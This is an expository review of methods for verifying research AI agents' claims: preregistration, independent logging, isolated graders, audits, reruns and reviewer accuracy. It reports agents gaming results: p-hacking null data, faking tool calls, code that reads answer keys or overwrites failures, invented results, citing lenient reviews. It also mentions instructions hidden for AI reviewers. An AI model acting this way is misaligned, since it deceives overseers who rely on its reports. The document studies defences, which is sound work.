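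The 0.391 score is probably a little too high because it is the best score among twelve versions tested on the same questions. An earlier version reached 0.388. But eleven of the twelve beat the original 0.306, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

In the traffic task, XCIENTIST tested the component it kept by removing it, which raised the average error by 0.0042. The total improvement over Graph WaveNet was 0.032, so the component seems to account for only about 13% of the gain, unless other parts of the program make up for its absence. Removing a component that XCIENTIST had dropped as unhelpful changed the error by 0.0019. The table gives no spread across seeds for these two results, so they are weak grounds for keeping one component and dropping the other.

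### Fixing the analysis in advance

An agent that chooses its comparison after seeing the results can nearly always find a favorable one. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four leading coding agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, whereas an analysis chosen in advance would have produced one 5% of the time. Some agents tried to correct for the number of analyses they had run, but this did not solve the problem because they had also chosen which analyses to count after seeing the data.

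The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to a hypothesis, a comparison and a decision rule before they collect data. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), the steps that current systems most often omit are registering the main comparison, calculating how many runs it needs and disclosing every test.

Vaccaro (2026) answers several objections to preregistration in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. The paper is about behavioral studies whose subjects are language models, but the arguments apply equally to experiments that agents run.

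Vaccaro argues that registration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because it is easy to keep trying until something works. This is a reply to the objection that registering such experiments is pointless. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether an irrelevant number sways a model's estimates. The results ranged from a strong effect to a strong effect in the opposite direction, so a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion.

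Publishing the code is not enough, because it lets others repeat only the approach that the researcher reported and doesn't show the ones that the researcher abandoned.

The most serious objection to preregistration is that people can explore first and then register whatever worked. Vaccaro's template has researchers report their history of pilot experiments, but a dishonest researcher can falsify that too. An agent's history is easier to check than a person's, provided that a separate program logs every run and a server outside the agent's control dates the registration. A reader can then see what the agent had already tried when it made its prediction.

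Registration doesn't have to restrict the search. An agent can try a hundred edits overnight without registering any, then register only the comparison between the baseline and its final candidate.

*Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (Lu, 2026) describes an autonomous research agent that followed such a procedure for three months. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, tested ideas from physics for compressing language models. It committed its predictions to a public repository before each pilot experiment, and an idea passed only if its effect exceeded the noise by three standard deviations over at least three seeds. Of the four pilots Lu describes, three failed and one had mixed results. In the project's full catalog, 17 of 18 completed studies are negative. Few agents' reports contain so many negative results, which is some evidence that the procedure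 worked.

The project included a program to block the publication of any paper without an earlier registration, but Lu found no evidence that it had ever been connected. It would not have worked anyway, because it detected no numerical claims in Lu's paper and interpreted "50K tokens" as a temperature of 50 kelvin. It would have approved everything, so anyone who relied on it would have been worse off than with no program.

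Lu's project also shows that registration doesn't protect against faulty measurement. The agent registered the decision rule for one check in advance and followed it, and the check passed with a correlation of 0.523 between two measurements. Lu later discovered that, on average, 84% of the text positions used for one of the measurements were filler. Without the filler, the correlation was 0.047.

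Researchers can also break a registration and still benefit from it. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, reports five consecutive runs of an agent that chose its own research questions. Four were preregistered. Fujimura added the other, a pilot, by amending the registration after seeing the results of three of those four. Because the paper discloses this, readers can judge the four preregistered runs without the pilot.

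### Logging every run

A registration is of limited use if the log omits inconvenient runs. Failed runs are particularly easy to lose, and losing them can make an agent look better. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) describes a benchmark that for this reason keeps records of every attempt, including those that ended in a crash or an unreadable answer.

Wong (2026), in *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation*, takes the logging away from the agent. A separate program, the control plane, handles each trial as follows:

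1. The agent proposes one change.
2. The control plane checks that the change affects only permitted files. If not, it records an invalid trial and runs nothing.
3. It writes a marker file and starts the training. If the process crashes, the marker remains, and no new trial can begin until the log contains an entry for the failed one.
4. It reads the score and decides by a fixed rule whether to keep the change.
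5. It adds one permanent entry to the log with the proposal, a hash of the change, the location of the raw output, the score, the decision and the type of any failure.

Wong ran 1,445 trials on six tasks this way, and all of them have complete entries. As Wong says, this follows from the design and is not an experimental finding. Wong's comparison with a loop that logged only successful trials is more useful, because that loop left no record of 43 of 50 trials. In another experiment, all 120 trials failed, so a log of only successes would have been empty and could not have shown that the experiment was run.

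A log can be complete even when the decisions in it are wrong. Wong's control plane keeps a change whenever its score beats the current best, so it can keep changes that scored well by luck, as autoresearch does. But readers can see from the log how many attempts there were.

Many agents write their own logs instead. Trehan and Chopra had theirs write an entry after every session and told it never to delete or summarize earlier ones. Safdar and Saadeldin saved each successful change in version control but relied on the agent's own log for the rejected ones. When that log grew too long to take in at once, the agent wrote a summary of what it called empirical laws.

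Such notes help an agent keep track of its work, but as evidence they have the same weakness as its report, because the agent wrote both. In Safdar and Saadeldin's project, a tracking service also kept an independent log of every job's training curves. If a reader found 120 jobs in that log but only 100 experiments in the agent's notes, they would know to ask about the other 20.

Good logs can also help reviewers clear an agent of suspicion. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers read the raw model calls and all the code that agents had committed in two projects, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favor of negative results. Readers could not have learned this from the final papers alone.

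Even with a complete log, the reader must work out which entry supports which sentence. According to *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026), existing tools track runs, settings and files, but can miss the claim, the evidence it cites, the value taken from that evidence and the result of checking it. The paper proposes a standard record that links all four. Such a record would have helped Alfaqeeh and colleagues, whose automatic checker had to guess the link from similar wording.

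### Keeping the test and the grader out of reach

Logs show what an agent did with the files it could access, but it is safer to keep the answers out of those files. In the benchmark used in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, each trial starts in a fresh folder that holds only the task, a table of observations and an empty workspace. The benchmark keeps the correct answers, the grading code and the results of earlier trials elsewhere.

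But the agent can still run commands on a shared computer, so it might find those files by looking outside its folder. The benchmark's designers acknowledge that their setup is not a security barrier, and they log the agent's commands to check where it looked.

A report should describe how the developers blocked the agent's access, not just state that it had none. An instruction not to open a file is the weakest protection, a permission setting is stronger, and grading on a separate machine is stronger still. The computer, not the agent, should record the agent's commands, since the agents in the Hugging Face incident faked some of their own tool calls.

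### Deciding on more than one score

An agent can follow all of these rules and still select a harmful version, because an average can hide a large loss in one part of the data. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) call this aggregate-verifier inversion, meaning that the overall score ranks the worse of two candidates first.

In one example, an agent running on GPT-5.5 tried to improve a model that predicts how much land burns in different parts of the world. The model predicted too much fire in regions where little burns, so the agent looked for ways to lower the model's predictions. Lowering them helps in those regions but can ruin the predictions for boreal forests, which do burn.

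| Candidate | Overall score | Change in boreal score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 | Rejected |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 | Accepted |

The difference of 0.0007 in the overall score is within the noise, but the boreal loss is large. An agent that selected candidates by overall score would have chosen the one that made the boreal predictions worse.

Srinivasan and Paragiri want to replace the score with an audit of each serious candidate's effects. The audit records where the candidate helps, where it harms, what it leaves unchanged, and which property of the inputs separates where it helps from where it harms. It must also include a small test of that property. The candidate then gets one of five labels: a score winner that fails the audit, a candidate that passes on both score and audit, a tradeoff, an informative failure, or a rejected shortcut.

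A program outside the agent applies the audit, with advice from a second language model. The program can reject a candidate the agent has accepted and restart a search the agent has ended. Srinivasan and Paragiri argue that instructions in the agent's prompt can't do either, because the agent would be judging its own work and couldn't act once it had stopped. They also tried better prompts, but the agent still stopped after one shallow pass.

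The evidence is thin, as the paper acknowledges, because the clearest example comes from a single run. The judge was also the same model as the agent, so the two may share blind spots. This kind of audit can also be too strict, because a judge that examines enough regions can find a loss somewhere for almost any candidate. It would be fairer to name the protected regions, and the largest acceptable loss in each, before the search begins.

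For the leaf classifier, the audit would be a table of accuracy by species. A 2-point overall gain could hide a 10-point loss on one of the ten species if the other nine gained 3.3 points each. But with only about 100 validation photographs per species, the accuracy for each species has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so a small loss is weak evidence of a real decline.

### Cost and empty forms

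*The AutoResearch Moment* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every automated project publish six items: an objective sheet, the program's boundaries, a trace of the search, a verification ledger, a provenance bundle, and a map of who did what. It argues that agents have made successful runs easy to produce, so what matters is whether a claim is admissible, meaning that others can inspect its objective, evidence and verification.

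An agent can fill in six documents in minutes, which weakens the main practical objection that they are a burden to complete. But it also makes the documents less informative. The effort a person puts into completing a long form carefully is some evidence of care, and that evidence is missing when an agent completes it. An agent's statement that it compared the methods fairly is therefore very weak evidence that it did. The useful entries are those that a separate program generates or that an outsider could prove wrong, such as a hash, a list of runs or a predicted loss.

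Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, also wants research tools to record work automatically as it proceeds. Mo recognizes that this takes storage, can expose sensitive data, and could put small research groups at a disadvantage. To limit the work of checking, Mo suggests automatic checks on everything, human inspection of a random sample and anything flagged, and full review only for high-stakes claims.

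### Independent reruns

Rerunning the work without relying on the agent's records is the strongest way to address doubts about them. An outsider can do this at three levels, each requiring more resources than the last.

The easiest check is to recalculate the reported numbers from the saved results. Fujimura's agent had to provide a single command that regenerates every number, table and figure without calling an AI model. A reviewer from another model family used it to recompute the results in the first drafts of all five papers. Recalculation catches copying errors, but it can't reveal that a saved result was lucky or that the harness was faulty.

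Retraining both versions with new seeds tests whether the gain was luck. The files from an improvement claim cannot test this, because they can show only that a run produced a number, not that the result would repeat. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) would not count retraining as auditing. It calls a research agent auditable only if others can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to produce them, and it says that systems that require new experiments fail this test. That standard is sensible for literature reviews, but improvement claims need reruns, which can also take much less compute than the search. After a night of 100 autoresearch experiments, comparing the baseline and the finalist on eight new seeds each takes 16 runs.

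The most expensive option is to rerun the agent. Gunsilius and colleagues do this to correct for agents that choose an analysis because its result looks good. They replay the agent many times on random parts of the data and count how often it picks the same analysis again. They then calculate

λ = how often the agent picks the analysis when its result looks at least as good as the original ÷ how often it picks the analysis overall

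λ is the rate at which the agent picks an analysis when its result looks good, divided by the rate at which it picks that analysis across all replays. If the results don't influence the agent's choice, λ is 1. By Bayes' rule, the corrected p-value is λ times the reported one. For example, if an agent picks an analysis in 30% of all replays, but in 60% of those where the result looks good, λ is 2. A reported p-value of 0.03 then becomes 0.06, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

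This method doesn't depend on the agent's account of its motives. In one application, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search for good results, yet it chose an analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant as when it wasn't. The method does assume that the agent accurately describes the analysis it chose and that its selection habits are stable. Each correction also takes many full runs of the agent, which would be impractical for a project that lasted weeks.

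A rerun does not remove every doubt. Running the same code again repeats its bugs, so it would not have exposed the filler in Lu's data or a harness that skips blurred photographs. The outsider has to write a new harness or use new data to find such faults. Reruns also do not show the attempts that the agent left out of its report. If the work relied on a commercial model that the provider has since changed, an exact rerun may be impossible, which is why Mo wants researchers to archive every prompt and output.

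Mo argues that if people can't keep up with the agents' output, AI systems will have to do much of the rerunning, and somebody will then have to verify their work too. Mo thinks this chain of checks can end only in human judgment. A rerun at least shortens the chain, because a score computed on an outsider's machine doesn't depend on whether the original agent's report was truthful.

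## How well people and AI reviewers catch false claims

Few readers will go through an agent's logs or rerun its experiments. Most rely on a reviewer, which is increasingly an AI system. A reviewer can miss a false claim or object to a sound one, so measuring its accuracy takes more than one number. Recall is the share of real faults the reviewer catches, the false alarm rate is the share of sound reports it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. A reviewer that flagged everything would have perfect recall, so recall means little without the false alarm rate or precision.

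### One auditor, with and without the files

Luo and colleagues tested how The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory choose datasets, metrics and results, and then tested whether an AI auditor could spot bad choices. For each of four faults, they collected 200 examples from projects by the two systems, half with the fault and half without. Some faults were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers inserted them. For example, they created cases of training on test data by editing the code so that the training set included the test set, and then changing the logs to match.

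The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. It received instructions about one fault at a time and answered yes or no. Its accuracy was 51.4% with only the paper, about the same as a coin toss, and rose to 74.0% when it also had the logs and code.

| Fault | Recall, paper only | False alarms, paper only | Recall, with files | False alarms, with files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
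| Training on test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misusing metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best test result | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47.0% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

Luo and colleagues attribute the improvement to the contents of the logs and code. The logs list every experiment, so an auditor can compare the reported result with the ones the agent left out. The code shows how the agent split the data, which exposes training on test data. This explanation is plausible, but the auditor always received the logs and code together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

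Part of the improvement also came from the test's design. The researchers describe inserting the test-data fault into the code and logs, but don't mention changing the paper. If the paper stayed the same, an auditor who read only the paper had no sign of the fault to find. This is unfair to the auditor but realistic, because an agent that accidentally trains on test data won't mention it in its paper either.

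A false alarm rate of 30% is a serious problem when faults are uncommon. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports contain a fault. At its overall rates when given the files, the auditor would flag 78 of those 100 reports and 270 of the 900 without the fault, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct. If half of the reports contained the fault, 72% of its flags would be correct. The auditor is therefore much more useful for checking an unreliable agent than a reliable one.

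Current models would probably do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash. But a reviewer usually has to find faults without knowing which kind to look for, which is harder than answering Luo and colleagues' questions. Access to the files should still help reviewers, even if the exact percentages change. Zhang and colleagues' results also support this, since scores for agents' papers fell when reviewers could see the files. An auditor still has to find the right file, though. In the audit of XCIENTIST, people overturned some of the AI auditor's verdicts because it had missed run records.

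### Reading the paper, reading the code and running it

The largest trial of agents checking each other's work is *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint by Samuel Schmidgall, Rehaan Ahmad and 41 co-authors, published on 19 November 2026. Maier (2026) describes it in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. Most of their experiments trained or examined language models of up to 14 billion parameters, so their work resembles that of the agents in earlier sections.

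The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from. Agents also recomputed headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. This is a much better record than that of the agents in *Into the Unknown*, whose papers often contradicted their logs.

One laboratory's agents founded a journal in the final week, and at first its AI referees read only the text of each paper. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The corrected versions disclosed the limitation, but the referees treated a disclosed weakness like a hidden one, so their objections were almost no evidence that a paper was still broken. Such referees also give agents little reason to disclose a weakness, since the paper gets the same criticism either way.

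When the referees stopped working because their credits had run out, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes, it found a serious problem in each:

- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

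After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, the submission's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and its result was no longer statistically significant.

Reading the code was enough to find these faults, but running code helped show whether a criticism mattered. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the submitted data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 (49%) overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%). The referees judged seriousness better than chance, but an author who dismissed every minor criticism would have left many false conclusions in place.

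The agents were worse at judging what their results meant. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect. Some agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A ledger can't prevent these misinterpretations, because the numbers are real.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) led with the finding that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research. That finding deserves caution because it comes from two Gemini models that read only the text of the papers. In a basic check in the same project, none of the 21 text-only AI judges tested handled text with scrambled words properly. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results.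 Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

### Consistent errors

A smaller study separates the contributions of automatic tracing and an AI reader. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, started with 74 correct scientific programs and built a report, log and results file for each. Dong then made a faulty copy of each set. In 49 copies, the three files disagreed. In the other 25, Dong wrote the same wrong number into all three.

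A program that traced each number to its source flagged all 49 inconsistent copies and none of the 25 consistent ones, and it raised no false alarms. An AI auditor flagged 23 of the 25 consistent copies, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case, it calculated that a quantity should be 1 where the report gave 1,000. Two of the 23 flags rested on wrong calculations. The auditor also flagged 12 of the 74 clean reports, but in eight of those it had found a real defect that Dong had introduced by accident, so counting all 12 as false alarms would understate its accuracy.

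The success on consistent errors probably won't carry over to most improvement claims. The programs in this test produced a single number or a short list from small inputs, which the auditor could check by hand. Nobody can work out from the code that a leaf classifier will reach 82.9% accuracy, so someone has to run the training again to check a claim like that. Rerunning the programs worked well in Dong's test, but it missed four faults where the correct output was so close to zero that the comparison treated the wrong value as a rounding error.

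In Dong's tests, the AI auditor also did badly on faults that require comparing many rows of data. For instance, it missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows, which a few lines of code can detect. It makes sense to use a program for such faults and an AI reader for those that are harder to define.

An auditor's error rates can also change a lot with its instructions. In another test, Dong had the auditor check programs that each performed one step of a scientific problem. When the instructions opened with the whole problem, it flagged 87.7% of the defective programs and 68.7% of the correct ones over eight readings. When they named the single step as the task, these figures fell to 72.8% and 36.0%. Some of the objections under the first instructions were only that one step didn't solve the whole problem. A developer who quotes an auditor's recall should therefore also publish its instructions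 and false alarm rate.

AI models, including one that had designed the studies, made all the judgments about whether the auditor's reasoning was sound. The counts of flagged reports don't depend on those judgments, but the finding about the eight accidental defects does.

### The 99% figure

By the most optimistic measure, AI reviewers now find almost all errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, present CRED, a benchmark of errors in papers that estimate the effects of policies such as taxes and subsidies. They built it because they had used AI to generate 1,000 such papers and could not afford to have people check them all. The first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. About 18 months later, in February 2026, the best models found about 83%, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%.

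The 99% recall applies to papers with a single planted error. Recall was lower when a paper contained several errors, as agents' reports often do. The models' confidence scores were too unreliable to use for deciding which papers still needed a human reader.

The 99% recall also has no matching precision figure. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision with expert help, but on an older model, Codex 5.5 high, which had the best recall when they chose it. A model can raise its recall by flagging more, so the older model's precision may not hold for the newer one.

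Policy evaluation and improvement claims both concern whether a change caused an effect, but recall is probably lower for misattributed gains. A planted error is a change to an existing paper, so it often leaves a contradiction that a careful reader can find. A misattributed gain may be consistent with everything else in the report, as is the sentence "edge sharpening raises accuracy by 2 points" in the leaf report. Refuting that sentence would require a run that the agent never made.

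Missing ablations, undisclosed reruns and baselines that nobody reran are all omissions, which AI reviewers seem to be weak at finding. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors planted in ten papers, in which every system struggled with omissions. The same article reports that a group at the University of Chicago planted errors in papers from eight subject areas, and the group's best set-up found 71.6% of them.

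Dong also points out that nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble natural ones, or how common each type is in real papers. A reviewer could find 99% of planted errors but a much smaller share of the errors agents actually make. Dong cites SPOT, a 2025 benchmark in which Son and colleagues tested AI reviewers on real errors serious enough to require a published correction. No model found more than 21.1% of them or had a precision above 6.1%. These were older models, and CRED's results suggest that newer ones would find far more, so part of the gap between 21.1% and 99% comes from the models' age.

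Precision remains a problem with newer models, though. In November 2026, a widely shared post announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had helped find 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, looked at a few of them. One supposed error was the statement that a simulation agreed with observations. Torrey considered the statement somewhat generous but supported by evidence, and the AI's proposed correction relied too heavily on a method astronomers avoid using alone.

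Durrett concludes that many of the 872 are the AI's own errors. Torrey examined only papers he already knew, so his sample can't be used to estimate what share of the 872 are wrong. But it shows that experts may need to do a lot of work on a list of errors reported by a recent model before anyone can use it.

Authors can also try to manipulate AI reviewers. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, mentions cases of researchers hiding instructions to AI reviewers inside published figures. Luo and colleagues worry that research agents could do something similar, but didn't test for it. An agent that trains against an AI reviewer's scores might find such a trick on its own. Recall measured on papers without these tricks would then overstate how many of the agent's false claims the reviewer catches.

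### Experts grading their own questions

Human reviewers are not a very reliable standard either. The machine learning conference NeurIPS twice had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. NeurIPS also tells its reviewers that they don't have to verify every line.

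To get better judges, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues introduced the shadow evaluation in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (August 2026). An agent works on the main question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the result. The graders have spent months on the question, and the agent can't look up their answer.

Two evaluations used Claude Opus 4.8. In one, the agent was asked to study the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. In the other, it was asked to find a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike what it has processed before. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and graphics processors for experiments. The experts gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1 out of 6, both of which mean rejection.

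The experts objected mainly to reasoning and design. The agent working on tables found that a few signals from inside the model didn't work and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Most of the 552 abstracts in the study of 936 agents made the same mistake. David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, found that the agent had picked its personality traits by hand, hardly justified its small dataset, and used a measure that might be circular. Both experts found the writing hard to follow.

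The agents' AI reviewers had already raised many of these points. One wrote that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not show that nothing would work, which is nearly Nguyen's objection. Another pointed out that the traits in the personas paper were about the easiest possible choice. But the AI reviewers listed fatal problems among many minor ones without giving them enough weight, and usually recommended a "weak reject" when the experts had no doubts about rejecting the paper.

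The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The tables agent went through ten rounds of review and revision without changing its basic approach. Both agents gave too much weight to their most lenient reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, and cited its favorable verdict in their final reports. If a developer lets an agent choose which review to mention, the agent will probably choose a favorable one.

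AI review sometimes led to a useful check. After a negative first review, the personas agent tested a rival method with the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned its main claim. Agents often omit this kind of fair baseline comparison. Kirgis and colleagues also found five cases in which helper agents had invented or misrepresented results. The lead agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five before the final draft.

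Reading the records was more reliable than relying on expert expectations. Before the experiment, 7 of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would cherry-pick results or test many analyses until one worked, but the code and raw model calls showed no significant cheating of this kind.

Two cases are too few to estimate how well experts or AI reviewers catch false claims. The experts knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Members of the core team had also publicly doubted that AI would soon improve itself without human help, and they chose the papers and interpreted the logs. The team published the reviews, and others can also check the agent's work for the personas paper.

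Because both papers were bad, the evaluations can't show whether the AI reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones or just reject everything. Testing this would require giving them good papers too. The final papers also reported mainly negative findings, so the experts never had to decide whether a claimed improvement was real or what had caused it. Their reviews are good evidence about weak reasoning, but little evidence of how often an expert would notice that an improvement came from a lucky random seed, or that the change credited with it had no effect. Neither experts nor AI reviewers can see the missing runs if they are given only a PDF.

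### What each check costs

The available figures are in different units and come from different projects, but they span a very wide range.

| Check | Cost |
|---|---|
| AI referee in the agents' journal | About 4 cents per review ($52.65 for 1,408) |
| Agent editor reading the code | About 5 minutes per submission |
| Review by refine.ink, a commercial AI tool | $60 |
| Retraining a baseline and a finalist on eight seeds each, in autoresearch | 80 minutes on one graphics processor |
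| Review by an expert on the same question | Days of the expert's time |

AI review is also getting cheaper. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the lowest price for 50% recall on CRED fell about 90-fold in a year. They got good value from combining several models, mostly open-weight ones.

Even cheap reviews can create a lot of work if people have to deal with the false alarms. In the example with 1,000 reports, the auditor raised 348 flags to catch 78 faulty reports. If an expert spent one day on each flag, checking them all would take 348 working days. Retraining all 348 at autoresearch's scale would take 464 hours on one graphics processor, or about 19 days. Retraining would identify the gains that were due to luck, but not those that came from errors a rerun repeats.

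Retraining takes more compute as models get larger, while the effort of reading a report stays about the same. If a model takes weeks to train, running eight seeds per version may be impractical. The reviewer then has to rely on the logs and code from the original run, or on a smaller version of the experiment, where the gain may differ from the gain at full size.
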